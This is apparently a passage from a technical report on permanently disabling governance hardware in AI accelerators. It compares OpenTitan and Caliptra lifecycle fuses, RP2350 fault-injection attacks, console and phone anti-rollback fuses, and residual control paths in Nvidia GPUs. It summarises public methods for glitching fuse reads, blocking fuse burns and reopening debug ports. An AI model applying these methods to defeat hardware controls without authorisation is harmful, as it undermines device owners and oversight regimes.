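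Many designs let the manufacturer reopen a closed debug port with a secret value or a signature. Otherwise, the manufacturer could find out very little about a chip that fails in use and is returned by the customer. STMicroelectronics' *Product state* describes a "closed" state for its microcontrollers in which debug access is "only accessible through debug authentication". Someone who passes the authentication can also return the chip partly or fully to an earlier, more open state. CHIPS Alliance, the group behind Caliptra, likewise writes that certain security states deliberately give an outside operator "full invasive capabilities" for debugging.

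A manufacturer's statement that a port is disabled may therefore mean only that most people can't open it. If the same were true of a retired guarantee processor, anyone with the credential could restart it through the debug port, so a residual control path would remain even if the fuse were perfectly burnt.

### OpenTitan's lifecycle states

In OpenTitan, a single circuit, the lifecycle controller, controls whether debugging, testing and ordinary code are allowed, based on a lifecycle state in OTP memory. OpenTitan's *Life Cycle Controller Technical Specification* notes that its designers have taped out the circuit (finished its layout for manufacture) as part of a chip called Earl Grey 1.0.0.

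A new chip starts in a raw state, goes through a series of locked and unlocked test states, and then enters a development or production state. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* defines the states that matter most for a comparison with retirement:

| State | Runs code | Debug port | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Closed | Return (with a secret token), scrap |
| Production-end | Yes | Closed | Scrap |
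| Return | Yes | Open | Scrap |
| Scrap | No | Closed | None |

The manufacturer can regain access to a chip in production by moving it to the return state, which requires a token unique to that chip. Because this access could be abused to spy on the owner, the hardware first erases the owner's data and code from the flash memory. The chip also uses its lifecycle state as one input when calculating its keys, so the keys change in the return state and anything the owner encrypted under the old ones stays unreadable. A chip that has entered the return state can never go back to production.

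OpenTitan's designers decided against a temporary debug unlock for production chips. They would have had to limit it by time and number of restarts, and require a fresh signature each time so that nobody could reuse an old one. They also considered it too dangerous, because an outsider could take over the device without the processor detecting it.

The scrap state shuts down everything except a port for reading the chip's state. Entering it requires neither a token nor the owner's consent. It is the closest of these states to a retirement fuse for a security processor, although it is meant to end the life of the whole chip.

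### How the encoding prevents a return

OpenTitan stores the state in 20 words, each with 16 bits of data plus 6 bits for error correction. A word can take six values, named 0, A, B, K, L and ONE. Each value after the first keeps all the burnt bits of the one before it and adds four more, including check bits. The controller can therefore move a word to the next value later without causing an error, which avoids the conflict between error correction and later burns in the RP2350's memory.

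The values also determine which changes are physically possible. Word 12, for example, has the value B in production, K in the return state and L in production-end. Burning four more bits in this word changes B to K, so a production chip can reach the return state. Changing a production-end chip's L to K would require four burnt bits to become intact again. The same is true of word 16. Even an attacker with full control of the programming circuit couldn't burn a production-end chip into the return state.

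A designer could use the same idea to protect a retired controller from later burns. The code for "retired" would contain burnt bits that must be intact in any state that gives someone control over the chip. The one gap is that later burns could still put a retired accelerator into a destruction state if its code were all 1s, like the code for OpenTitan's scrap state, because burning can reach such a code from every other state.

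The long code also makes misreading harder. Going from the production state to the return state changes all 20 words and, in the published encoding, burns 96 more bits. To make the chip read one state as the other, an attacker would have to correctly alter most of those bits on their way to the register. Each chip maker also generates its own random values for A, B, K and L and keeps them secret. A careless disturbance would almost certainly produce an invalid code, which has the same disabling effect as the scrap state until the next restart.

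OpenTitan's OTP controller reads the state three times before the chip starts. The first pass fills the register, and the second and third compare the register with the fuses, once in ascending and once in descending order. The controller repeats the comparison at irregular intervals while the chip is running. If it finds a difference, it raises an alarm and returns its outputs to their defaults.

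The controller's protection against token guessing could make a retirement fuse unusable. The controller allows at most 24 state changes and attempts over the chip's life, and it burns a mark for each attempt before checking the token. After the twenty-fourth, the chip stays in its current state. If retirement worked under the same limit, a saboteur with access to the interface could use up the remaining attempts with wrong tokens, and nobody could ever retire that controller.

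A logic error can interrupt the shutdown signal even when the fuses work correctly. Open Se Cura's *Add scrap state for main FSM*, a note on a code change, describes an early error of this kind in the OpenTitan controller. The scrap state sent out a shutdown signal that also reset the outputs of the OTP memory. The lifecycle controller was still reading those outputs, so it took in an invalid state, and the shutdown signal briefly went off before coming back on. The designers fixed this by giving the scrap state its own place in the controller's sequence.

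### Caliptra's signed debug access

Caliptra is a closer comparison because chip makers build it into large data-centre chips. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (version 2.1, October 2025) reuses OpenTitan's lifecycle controller and most of its states. As in OpenTitan, a chip in the production-end state can never enter the return state. But Caliptra adds a second route to the debug port, and that route remains available in production-end.

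To use this unlock, an operator sets a pin on the chip before it starts, and the hardware erases Caliptra's own secrets. The chip then issues a random challenge, which the operator returns with two signatures, one of which uses an algorithm designed to resist quantum computers. Caliptra compares a fingerprint of the operator's public keys with one that the manufacturer stored in the fuses. If everything matches, it grants one of up to eight levels of access. The surrounding chip's designer decides what most of those levels give access to. The *Provisioning Guide* lists this kind of unlock only for ordinary production, so the two documents are not fully consistent about production-end.

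If the hardware specification is right, whoever holds the signing keys still controls a Caliptra chip's debug port after the chip has been burned into its most restrictive working state. The lifecycle fuse permanently stops the chip from returning to an earlier state, but debug access through the signing keys depends on other fuses and logic. A retirement fuse could have the same weakness if its designers overlooked one of the ways into the controller.

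Only the scrap state closes both routes. In that state, Caliptra's core stays in reset and so never executes code. Unlike OpenTitan, Caliptra also requires a signal on a dedicated pin to enter either the return or the scrap state. A remote command alone is therefore not enough, unless the board's designer has connected the pin to something that software controls.

But scrapping Caliptra would also disable the accelerator. In the configuration this specification covers, Caliptra checks and loads the firmware for the rest of the chip, and CHIPS Alliance describes a scrapped device as "completely dead".

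### The RP2350 hacking challenge

The best public evidence on whether fused-off circuits stay off comes from a competition. Raspberry Pi launched the RP2350 in August 2024 with several defences against fault injection. *Can you hack our new chip* explains that the company had already hired outside specialists to test the chip and then, with the security firm Hextree, opened the testing to everyone at the DEF CON hacker conference. Contestants had to extract a secret value from the OTP memory of a locked chip. Raspberry Pi initially offered a $10,000 prize for one month. Nobody claimed it, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

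Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced the results in January 2025. Four entries had succeeded, and each won the full $20,000. Hextree, which Raspberry Pi had commissioned separately to evaluate the chip, had found another attack. All of them required physical access to the chip:

| Attacker | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Voltage fault while the chip read its fuses | Disabled processor cores ran, and the debug port opened |
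| Marius Muench | Voltage fault in the start-up software | Unsigned code ran |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser fault during the signature check | Unsigned code ran |
| IOActive | Ion-beam imaging, no fault | Recovered data from the antifuses, in pairs of bits |
| Hextree | Two electromagnetic faults | OTP memory stayed open for reading and writing |

Cullen's result matters most for a retirement fuse. The RP2350 has two kinds of processor core, Arm and RISC-V, and its owner can burn bits that disable either kind or close the debug port. After Cullen induced a fault in the chip, the RISC-V cores ran and the debug port was open, regardless of which bits had been burnt. The cores were still complete and connected, so a wrong setting was enough to start them. Tom's Hardware's *Raspberry Pi's RP2350 Hacking Challenge results announced* (2025) puts "permanently disabled" in quotation marks when it describes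 these cores.

To guard against this kind of fault, the RP2350 read a word with a known value, called a guard word, alongside each critical setting. A wrong guard word would show that something had disturbed the read. Cullen's fault produced a wrong setting without a wrong guard word, and that setting happened to be a valid one that allowed debugging. In OpenTitan's encoding, the same substitution would very probably have given an invalid state, although nobody appears to have published this experiment.

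The attacks by Muench and Courdesses show that firmware checks can be bypassed without changing the fuses or their readings. The attacks made the processor run code that secure boot should have rejected. If a retired controller depended on the same start-up code, such an attack could load firmware that ignored the retirement bit.

Hextree's attack allowed writing as well as reading, so an owner who wanted to escape an agreement could use such access to burn a retirement fuse without permission. That burn would be genuine and permanent, whereas a faked reading lasts only until the chip next starts.

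Muench, Cullen and colleagues published the attacks in a joint paper, *Security through Transparency* (August 2025). They count five attacks that break the chip's secure-boot guarantees using voltage, electromagnetic and laser faults, and treat the imaging of the antifuses separately. They also report that their attacks re-enabled disabled cores and debug ports.

Other microcontrollers have had similar problems. In 2020 a researcher publishing as LimitedResults used a voltage fault to reopen the locked debug port of Nordic Semiconductor's nRF52840. That chip keeps its lock setting in flash memory rather than in a fuse, so the case is evidence that a lock bit can be misread, but it isn't evidence about fuses.

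### What the manufacturer could repair

When Raspberry Pi published the results, owners could block two of the attacks by burning further configuration bits, though one of these remedies also prevented updates over USB. The company had no remedy on existing chips for Cullen's attack or the laser attack.

Raspberry Pi fixed the flaws behind Cullen's attack and three other fault attacks in a new version of the RP2350 chip, called A4, at the end of July 2025. According to *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, engineers changed the circuits around the one-time programmable (OTP) memory to stop Cullen's attack, and rewrote parts of the permanent start-up code to stop the other three. They did not fix the chip's weakness to ion-beam imaging, so they recommend storing secrets in a form that is harder to recover. Raspberry Pi stopped making the original version and withdrew its remaining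 stock.

The chips already in use kept the flaw because no update can change the circuit that reads the fuses. A manufacturer that found such a flaw in 10,000 installed accelerators would face the same problem at far greater cost. It would have to replace the accelerators or rely on guards and cameras to keep attackers away.

How much this would matter depends on who has physical access to the chips. Before retirement, the owner has access and may want to fake a burn, so a misread fuse is a serious threat to the agreement. After retirement, the owner still has access but no reason to revive the controller. An outsider who wanted to revive it would need to reach the machine, for instance by seizing it or during a repair, and repeat the fault at every start. None of the RP2350 attacks would have let a former authority revive controllers over a network.

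### How well the defences work

Designers usually combine several defences. OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces* lists those in the lifecycle controller, including a sequence that only moves forwards and codes for its internal steps that differ from each other in many bits. The list shows what the designers intended, not how the chip behaves under attack. The RP2350 has been through a harder public test.

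Its glitch detectors, which watch for sudden disturbances and halt the chip, did badly. Hextree found that even at the highest sensitivity, the detectors missed enough voltage faults to make an attack feasible with some effort, though they caught many. Electromagnetic pulses affect only a small area of the chip, and Hextree could inject them without setting off the detectors. Courdesses used a laser for the same reason. The chip also inserts random delays to make faults harder to time, but Hextree could measure the delays from outside.

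Repeated checks should help more, because an attacker has to defeat all of them in a single start. Suppose a fault gets past a check once in every 1,000 attempts, and the attacker can restart the chip once a second. On average, one check would then hold for about 17 minutes, two independent checks for about 12 days, and three for about 32 years.

The checks are rarely that independent. A single disturbance can affect two reads if they share a power supply or happen close together, as Cullen's attack on the guard words showed. Hextree's attack needed two separate faults and still worked "with reasonable reliability". Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated the effectiveness of its glitch detectors, the difficulty of injecting several faults, and the cost of laser equipment.

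The A4 version has also faced a public challenge, but it tested the encryption code that protects firmware rather than the repaired fuse reader. In early 2026, Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) reported no winner after almost six months, which is encouraging for the encryption code.

Stopping the clock or cutting the power adds protection only if the switch that does it has its own fuse bits and reading circuit. If that switch shares a register with the enable signal, one wrong value defeats both. A retirement design could therefore use separate groups of fuses, each with its own reading circuit, to hold the guarantee processor in reset, stop its clock and cut its power. The processor would then stay stopped even if one reading circuit had a fault. The design could also destroy the processor's signing key, so that an attacker who got past all the reading circuits still couldn't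 use the revived processor to sign certificates with its old key.

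## What do the fuses in game consoles and phones show?

Game consoles and phones have exposed fuses to far more people than the handful of specialists who attacked the RP2350 for a prize. Millions of people own these devices, and some badly wanted to run software that the manufacturer had blocked. The Xbox 360, the Nintendo Switch, Samsung's Knox phones and recent Android phones all use one-way records of this kind, and people have tried to get round most of them. Most of the detail about the consoles comes from people who reverse-engineered the software.

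### Xbox 360: a counter of updates

Microsoft released the Xbox 360 in 2005 with 768 eFuses in its main processor. Free60's *Understanding the Xbox 360's Fusesets*, a page by the volunteers who brought Linux to the console, lists what the fuses hold. Some store a secret key unique to each console. Others mark the console as a retail or developer unit and disable the processor's debug port. The rest include two anti-rollback counters. One counts updates to an early bootloader, a small program that checks and starts the next stage of software, and the other counts updates to the main system software. The system counter has 320 bits, enough for roughly 80 updates at four bits each.

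Microsoft originally planned to burn fuses only when an update fixed a critical flaw. One such flaw was in the hypervisor, the program that controls the rest of the console's software and blocks unsigned code. Later, Microsoft burned fuses with every update.

At start-up, a bootloader compares the system counter with a number stored in flash memory next to the system software. If they differ, the console stops and flashes red lights. The console therefore would not start if its owner copied an old, flawed version of the software back into flash memory.

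Some owners responded by preventing the burn. The programming voltage depended on a circuit on the mainboard, and according to Free60, removing one small resistor left the console unable to burn its fuses. The owner could then install an update and still go back to the old version. After a large update in 2008, however, a console without the resistor halted with a system error. Putting the resistor back usually cleared the error.

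Someone who wanted governance controllers to stay active could sabotage a retirement burn in the same way if the programming voltage came from the circuit board. The charge pump that Hutchins and colleagues built would remove this weak point because it produces the voltage inside the chip. A margin read after the burn would expose sabotage in either design.

Other owners let the fuses burn and changed the number in flash memory to match them. Only the console's own key, not Microsoft's signature, protected that number, so anyone who had extracted the key could edit it. In 2007, hackers found a way to forge the protection without the key, by measuring how long the console took to reject wrong guesses. Microsoft fixed the flaw in early 2008.

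The early bootloader's counter held up much better. Its reference number was part of a program that Microsoft had signed, so editing it would invalidate the signature and the console would stop. In August 2009, Microsoft released an update that replaced this bootloader and burned the corresponding fuse. Free60 reports that a console with the update could not return to the vulnerable version even if its owner knew the console's key. The two counters used the same kind of fuse in the same processor, but they differed in who could change the number that the fuses were compared with. A retirement fuse could avoid depending on such a number if its bit simply meant "retired" and did not have to match a second record.

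The attack that Microsoft was trying to block in 2009 also bypassed another of the console's fuses. The factory had blown that fuse to disable the main processor's debug port, but the attackers used the graphics chip's debug port, which still worked and could write to the same memory.

The fuse counters protected the console until August 2011, when a hacker called GliGli published a fault-injection attack. A small board soldered into the console disturbed the processor as it compared two values, so that the comparison wrongly passed. The console could then run an altered system regardless of what its fuses recorded. Attempts often failed, so the modified console restarted until one succeeded. Microsoft kept revising the bootloaders to make the attack harder, but no software update could remove the underlying weakness. A redesigned mainboard blocked the attack about three years later.

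In February 2025, a programmer called Grimdoomer released an attack on the newest system software, which dates from November 2019. Free60's *Bad Update Hack* describes the attack as working on every model, using software alone. The anti-rollback counter couldn't stop it, because the counter only blocks a return to older versions with known flaws, and this flaw was in the latest version.

A console with burnt fuses still runs current software normally. Owners who stayed on an old version could also keep playing, but they lost access to Microsoft's online service, which required the latest software.

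### Nintendo Switch: a check that starts too late

The Nintendo Switch, released in 2017, uses an Nvidia chip called the Tegra X1, whose fuses also record how far the system software has advanced. *Fuses*, a page on the Switchbrew wiki that Switch researchers maintain, describes how a bootloader counts the burnt fuses and compares the total with the number its own version expects.

Version 4.1.0 of the system software, for example, expects five burnt fuses, and version 8.1.0 expects ten. If an owner updates a console from 4.1.0 to 8.1.0, the new bootloader finds only five. It switches on fuse programming, burns five more, switches programming off, restarts the console and repeats the check. If the owner then reinstalls 4.1.0, the old bootloader finds ten burnt fuses where it expects five, and halts immediately.

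Switchbrew also shows that the chip keeps the count in two 32-bit words and stores each word twice. By late 2025, Nintendo's software had used 22 fuses, so the counter was in no danger of running out.

In an FAQ on Switch hacking, Qyriad rejects several proposals for reversing the burn, including soldering a wire across the burnt fuses and putting in new ones, because the fuses are inside the main chip and nobody could realistically replace them and still have a working chip. Qyriad's alternative is to run other code before the bootloader checks the fuses.

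A flaw in the chip's boot ROM made this possible. The boot ROM is code fixed in the chip at the factory. It runs first when the console starts, before the bootloader that checks the fuses. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) explains that whoever takes control of the boot ROM controls the rest of the start-up process, and that neither Nintendo nor Nvidia can patch it after production. The ROM's contents were secret at first, but several researchers read them out by using a voltage fault to skip the instruction that locks the ROM against reading.

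According to a blog at the French engineering school EPITA, the hacker group fail0verflow showed the first successful attack of this type in a video in January 2018. Details of another attack, Fusée Gelée, became public that April. Fusée Gelée used a mistake in the ROM's USB recovery code to start the owner's software, which could then load a version of the system without running the fuse check. The attack didn't change the burnt fuses, and the original bootloader would still have counted them correctly if it had run.

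Nintendo also used fuses to fix new consoles. The Tegra X1 can read small corrections from its fuses at start-up and substitute them for parts of the ROM code. Switchbrew reports that later consoles left the factory with a correction for the USB flaw burnt into their fuses. Consoles that Nintendo had already sold kept the flaw, and they continued to run both Nintendo's software and any other software their owners chose to start.

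On a chip like the Tegra X1, someone who can still burn correction fuses may be able to change what the read-only memory (ROM) appears to contain. Switchbrew labels one of the corrections found on a Switch "a factory backdoor". A designer who put the retirement-fuse check in ROM to protect it from later updates would also have to block the burning of new corrections.

The timing of the check matters as much. On a retired accelerator, any code that runs before the chip reads the retirement fuse could start the guarantee processor. A hardware enable signal that stays off until the chip has read its fuses would prevent this.

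### Samsung Knox: a fuse that withdraws a service

Samsung announced Knox in 2013 to let employees keep work data on a personal phone. Knox creates a separate encrypted area for work applications, called the container. A single eFuse, which Samsung calls the warranty bit, records that someone has installed system software Samsung hasn't approved.

Samsung's warranty bit resembles a retirement fuse more closely than the consoles' counters do, because burning it permanently disables a function but leaves the phone working. According to Samsung, a phone with a burnt bit can no longer use services such as Knox Workspace or Samsung Pay. It can still make calls, run ordinary applications and start the unapproved software that caused the burn.

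*Secure Containers in Android* (Kanonov and Wool, 2016) explains how this works on the Galaxy S3 and S4. These phones divide the processor between two environments. Android runs in the normal one, and a small separate operating system runs in the secure one, called TrustZone, which Android cannot read or change. Each stage of startup checks the next, and if one finds altered system software, the phone burns the warranty bit.

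The main software that reads the bit runs in TrustZone. Creating a container requires a random key, which Android generates and passes to a key store in TrustZone. On the S3 with a burnt bit, the key store rejected the key and the container software stopped with an error. The phone can also no longer open an existing container. Samsung reasons that someone may have tampered with the phone to get at the data.

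Samsung reserved burning the bit for changes that the phone cannot isolate or recover from. If the phone catches an attack on the running kernel (the core of the operating system), it logs the event and restarts without burning anything. On later models, if a block of system data fails its check, the phone marks the block as corrupt and may get stuck restarting, but the owner can repair it by installing approved software. In a 2013 blog post quoted by Encyclopedia.pub, Peng Ning of Samsung wrote that the burn's "sole purpose" was to record that unapproved software had been on the device.

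Samsung's documents still conflict on whether installing an older version of Android burns the bit. *My Knox cloud services solutions don't start* states that installing an "older or unofficial" build does, while *Why do I see 'Your device is not authorized to enter Knox'*, updated in July 2023, states that going back to a previous version does not. The two pages may refer to different phones or software versions. Because nobody can reverse a burned bit, owners need a more exact rule.

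Owners who wanted full control of their phones without losing Knox tried to avoid triggering the burn. Kanonov and Wool managed this on the S4. They gained root access, or unrestricted control over Android, by exploiting a flaw in the running kernel instead of installing a different system. The phone still passed its start-up checks, so the bit stayed intact and Knox kept working while the researchers observed it from within the running system.

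They also restored Knox to "full functionality" on the S3, even though its fuse was burnt, by using a tool that changes Android applications as they run. The key store in TrustZone had read the fuse correctly and withheld the key, but much of the container ran in Android, where the researchers could alter it. It probably helped that Android had generated the key, so the container did not depend on a secret that only TrustZone held.

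These were Knox 1.0 phones from more than a decade ago. Kanonov and Wool found that later versions had better protection, so the same method may well fail on a current phone. But the S3 is direct evidence that people can revive a function that a fuse has disabled if the fuse only makes one component reject a request and leaves the rest of the function in place.

Much of the phone's secure side keeps running after the burn. TrustZone has to be active for its key store to read the bit and reject the key. TrustZone also handles attestation, in which the phone signs a statement about its condition for an employer's server. Once the bit is burnt, that statement can no longer describe the phone as secure. Another protection, for the kernel on later models, relies on calls to TrustZone that Samsung built into its own kernel, so this protection presumably stops working when an owner installs a kernel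 without those calls.

TrustZone also keeps its ability to read and write Android's memory, while Android still cannot read or write TrustZone's. The owner of a phone with a burnt warranty bit has lost the container and the payment service, but the phone still has an environment more privileged than Android, running code that the owner did not choose. If a retirement fuse worked like this on an accelerator, the guarantee processor would stop issuing certificates but keep its access to everything that passed in and out of the chip, which would be a residual control path.

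### Android anti-rollback: when old software no longer starts

Android phones from several manufacturers now have anti-rollback counters. Counters built from fuses are often thermometer counters, named for the way they fill up from one end. Microchip's *13.6.2 Anti-Rollback Counter* describes a 255-bit thermometer counter for a different kind of chip. The hardware converts the bits into a number from 0 to 255. The firmware can burn more bits but cannot overwrite the register that holds that number.

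Google introduced anti-rollback protection with Android 13. Android Authority reports that Google first used it on the Pixel 6 series, to prevent owners from returning to Android 12. It also reports that the protection ties the bootloader's version "to hardware". That phrase suggests a fuse or something equivalent, but does not establish that the Pixel keeps its version count in fuses.

Google raised the minimum version again in May 2025, and did the same for the Pixel 10, 10 Pro, 10 Pro XL and 10 Pro Fold in May 2026. According to 9to5Google's *Pixel 10’s May 2026 update prevents you from installing older Android versions* (2026), the same warning applies to the Pixel 6 and Pixel 8 series for the 2025 update. Once a phone has the new bootloader, it no longer accepts older bootloaders, so it can't install the Android versions that came with them.

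On the Pixel 10, the block on older versions takes effect only after the phone has started the new version once. If the phone raised its minimum version first and then failed to start the new software, it would have nothing left to run. A retirement procedure could follow the same order by starting the accelerator with its controller temporarily off, checking that it works, and only then burning the fuse.

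Android phones often keep two copies of the system software, so that if an update to one fails, they can start from the other. After the minimum version rises, the spare copy may be too old to start, so developers advise Pixel 10 owners to install the new bootloader for both copies. Android Authority reports complaints that a Pixel can become practically unusable if it enters certain deep recovery states. A Pixel with the new software otherwise works as before.

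OnePlus phones had a more serious problem in January 2026. Android Authority's *New OnePlus updates can permanently lock your phone's software future* (2026) reported that recent updates for the OnePlus 13 and 15 had added anti-rollback protection in hardware. The article advised people who install alternative operating systems to avoid builds ending in .500, .501 or .503. Skipping an update is another way to prevent a fuse from being burned, without soldering.

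Some owners found out too late. 9to5Google reproduced a warning from developers that installing any earlier system, including alternative systems made before the change, would brick the phone immediately. They also said existing repair tools would fail "because the fuse has been blown". The claim that a fuse was involved came from these developers, not OnePlus.

OnePlus gave a much milder account. After reports of bricked phones, Android Authority published a company statement on 27 January in *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026). OnePlus said it had "temporarily paused" downgrades from the affected versions for security reasons and promised to restore them in its next regular software update. 9to5Google also described the protection as a stopgap.

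A fuse cannot be temporarily burnt, but both accounts could still be true. If the counter stands at 3 and an older system is numbered 2, the manufacturer can relabel that system as version 3, sign it again and release it, and the phone will accept it. The owner cannot do this without the signing key. OnePlus may have had another method in mind, or the block may have been partly in software. Either way, a manufacturer with the key can often undo the practical effect of an anti-rollback fuse without changing the fuse.

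### Did anyone reset a burnt bit?

| Device | What the record shows | Result of a mismatch or burn | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360 | Number of updates | Console stops | Prevent the burn, edit the matching number, disturb the check, or attack current software |
| Nintendo Switch | Number of updates | Console halts, or burns the missing fuses and restarts | Start other software before the check |
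| Samsung Knox | Unapproved system software | Protected services end | Avoid triggering the burn, or alter the software that obeys it |
| Pixel and OnePlus | Oldest acceptable version | Old software does not start, and some phones become unusable | Stay off the update |

Nobody is known to have restored a burnt fuse in these cases, which fits the physics of the fuses. People instead prevented burns or got around their consequences. This is weaker evidence that burns are permanent than the number of devices suggests, because hackers who could skip the check on a Switch with a USB cable had no reason to spend months trying to repair microscopic metal inside its chip. The cases show that resetting a fuse was never the easiest attack, but not how hard it would be for someone with a laboratory and no alternative.

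Three of the attacks worked without preventing a burn or skipping a check. The Xbox 360 owners who edited the number in flash memory let the console burn its fuses and run its check, which passed because it compared the fuses with the edited number. On the Galaxy S3, TrustZone read the bit correctly and acted on it, but the researchers changed the software that was supposed to stop as a result. The Xbox 360 attack of 2025 did not involve the counter. A test of a retirement fuse would therefore have to cover everything between the bit and the function it is supposed to end, including any data that the bit is compared with.

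The consoles also provide little evidence of whether burnt fuses revert by themselves. If one of a Switch's ten burnt fuses began to read as intact, the bootloader would count nine, try to burn the missing one again and restart. If that worked, the owner would probably notice nothing. On an Xbox 360, the same fault would halt the console and turn on its red lights, which the owner might take for an ordinary breakdown. The controlled tests by Belova and colleagues are better evidence of whether fuses revert.

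### Fuses that tighten control

Microsoft, Nintendo and Google burned these fuses to limit what software owners could run. The manufacturer wanted the burn to be permanent, and the people trying to defeat it had the device and plenty of time, but no signing key. With a retirement fuse, the owner would be the one who wants the burn to last. The party most likely to want it undone would be a former authority or the manufacturer, who might hold the signing key but have no access to the machine.

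Most of the attacks above, like those on the RP2350, need physical access and would be of little use to that person. Signed software is the greater danger, but the consoles and phones provide little evidence about it because their manufacturers had no wish to defeat their own fuses. The check on the fuse count constrained owners, but it was in Nintendo's own software, so Nintendo could presumably have signed a bootloader that ignored the count at any time.

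The warranty bit comes closest to a release, since owners can burn it by installing an unapproved system, and many did so knowing they would lose Knox. But the burnt bit's effect depends on Samsung's software, which Samsung can change on any phone that still accepts its updates.

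## After the burn, what could still control the chip?

Suppose the data centre has burned its retirement fuses, all 10,000 guarantee processors are off, and no attack on the fuse readers can revive them. Each accelerator still contains many other small processors, and the server around it contains more. Most of them run firmware that only the firmware's maker can sign. Any of them could still be used to control the chip, depending on what it can reach and who can change its code.

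The best evidence comes from Nvidia's current accelerators, whose workings outside researchers have partly reconstructed, and from a processor in Intel PCs that owners have spent years trying to switch off.

### The processors inside an accelerator

An Nvidia chip typically contains 10 to 40 small cores based on RISC-V, an open processor design, according to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025). These cores manage power, memory and connections to other chips, among other functions.

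The GPU System Processor (GSP) matters most here. A server's operating system uses the accelerator through a program called the host driver. The driver sends high-level commands to the GSP, which turns them into changes to individual control registers. RISC-V International writes that the GSP has "full access to everything in the GPU", including the memory controllers. With suitable firmware, the GSP could presumably do much of the guarantee processor's job from inside the chip, by measuring the work, refusing some of it or stopping the chip. Petrie and Aarne list such cores as a possible place for governance logic because the cores have direct access to the chip's state and are hard to tamper with.

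On Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, another core, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), controls whether the GSP starts. Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* explains that the FSP starts from read-only code as soon as the chip has power, without waiting for the server's main processor. The driver then gives it the location of the first piece of GSP firmware and the signature. The FSP checks and starts this piece, which then checks and starts the rest. If the FSP did not start the firmware, the driver would have no GSP to communicate with, so the accelerator would be practically unusable. Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* describes an earlier version of these signature checks, current up to the Ampere generation, that verifies firmware after every reset.

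In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) studied a third core on Nvidia's H100, the Secure Processor (SEC2), while investigating confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from whoever runs the server. Most of the firmware is closed, so they intercepted traffic between the driver and the chip and compared it with Nvidia's patents. SEC2 appears to set up the protected mode and sign reports on the chip's condition. It can also reset the GPU and wipe its memory. A talk at an Nvidia conference attributed some of these tasks to the FSP instead, and Gu and colleagues could not determine which account was right for the H100. An owner trying to list every control path would face the same uncertainty.

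Some changes need no new firmware. The FSP gives access to settings that Nvidia calls "knobs", which control memory error correction, confidential computing and NVLink, the fast connection between accelerators. The chip stores a value for each knob and applies it on later boots. Linux kernel documentation doesn't specify who may change which knob. If someone could change the NVLink setting from outside, they might be able to break up a training cluster while every piece of firmware still passed its checks.

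### The driver, the network card and the board controller

The host driver could refuse work or report it. Part of it is open source, but the part that AI programs use most directly, Nvidia's CUDA software, is largely closed. The owner can at least choose which version to install. Petrie and Aarne similarly point out that checks in ordinary software can record how someone uses an accelerator but can't stop the owner from running different software.

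Network cards are harder to avoid, because large training runs depend on accelerators in different servers exchanging data. Petrie and Aarne consider the card a strong candidate for governance logic. It can observe this traffic and read the accelerator's memory without going through the server's main processor. A card with hostile firmware could therefore monitor the work, or block a large training run by dropping its traffic. It couldn't stop one accelerator from working alone. The owner can also replace the card with one from another manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne report that Amazon does this in some Nvidia systems.

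The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer that lets operators manage a server remotely. It can typically switch the power off, which would disable every accelerator in the server until someone switched it back on. Gu and colleagues also treat the BMC as a way to access a GPU's configuration. In some servers, the BMC sits on a plug-in module that the owner can replace without replacing the main board. Petrie and Aarne note that such a module can read the board's power consumption and that it may be possible to let it read the accelerator's memory. But an attacker could more easily feed the module false readings because it isn't on the main data path.

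Nvidia's rack-scale systems have still more controllers. The glossary to Nvidia's attestation guide lists BMCs and a "Platform Security Controller", an embedded security engine in some Nvidia devices. It also lists separate trays for computing and for the switches that connect the GPUs. Future memory chips may add another way to control the chip. Petrie and Aarne report that major memory manufacturers are trying to put processors into the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators use.

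### Repair tools, identity keys and sensors

Nvidia already burns fuses in Hopper GPUs after selling them. An Nvidia attestation advisory describes a tool that burns fuses to permanently switch off a faulty memory channel if diagnostics before a return find one. The GPU then continues to operate normally. This is the closest public precedent on an AI accelerator for a retirement fuse, which would permanently disable the governance hardware and leave the rest of the chip working. But it also means that someone with the right tool can still burn fuses in an installed accelerator. The advisory doesn't describe which other fuses the tool could burn or what permission it needs.

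Burning the fuses for the repair also changed the chip measurements that attestation compares with reference values. Older drivers did not accept the new measurements, so repaired GPUs failed the check although nobody had tampered with them. Nvidia's remedy was a newer driver. Retirement would probably cause the same problem, so the data centre would need new reference values before it burned its retirement fuses. Otherwise, its customers' software might reject all 10,000 accelerators.

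Debug credentials could give their holder even more access. A signed unlock may keep working after a chip has entered its most restrictive working state, as it can in Caliptra's design. Anyone who could use such an unlock on the accelerator might be able to read its memory, restrict its work or stop it.

Each Nvidia GPU also contains an identity key that Nvidia burns into its fuses during manufacture. The key supports the signed reports that prove to a customer that a GPU is genuine, which also let whoever receives them recognise a particular chip. It doesn't transmit anything or stop any calculation. The customer's software checks with an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates involved, as Gu and colleagues describe. If Nvidia revoked a retired accelerator's certificate, the accelerator would still run, but customers who require a valid report would refuse to use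 it. For a company that rents out computing power, that could be almost as damaging as a technical limit.

The enclosure's tamper sensors also remain a threat to the accelerator if the burn leaves them active.

### Why the signing key outlasts the fuse

Nvidia holds the key that signs the GSP's firmware, so after the burn it could still add a new control by signing a version that requires a regular licence. The retirement fuse would not affect this restriction, which would run outside the guarantee processor.

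More than one company may have this power. Petrie and Aarne point out that several manufacturers make components for each accelerator, so adding a restriction might not require help from the company that designed the main chip. An owner would then have to worry about several signing keys.

Chip companies, as well as governments, could impose new restrictions. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that companies could use such mechanisms to enforce their terms of service. Some customers have breached Nvidia's terms by connecting large numbers of its cheaper gaming GPUs to train AI. A company that could monitor its chips could restrict each product to its intended market. The manufacturer might therefore limit the data centre's chips again for commercial reasons, long after the two governments had lost interest.

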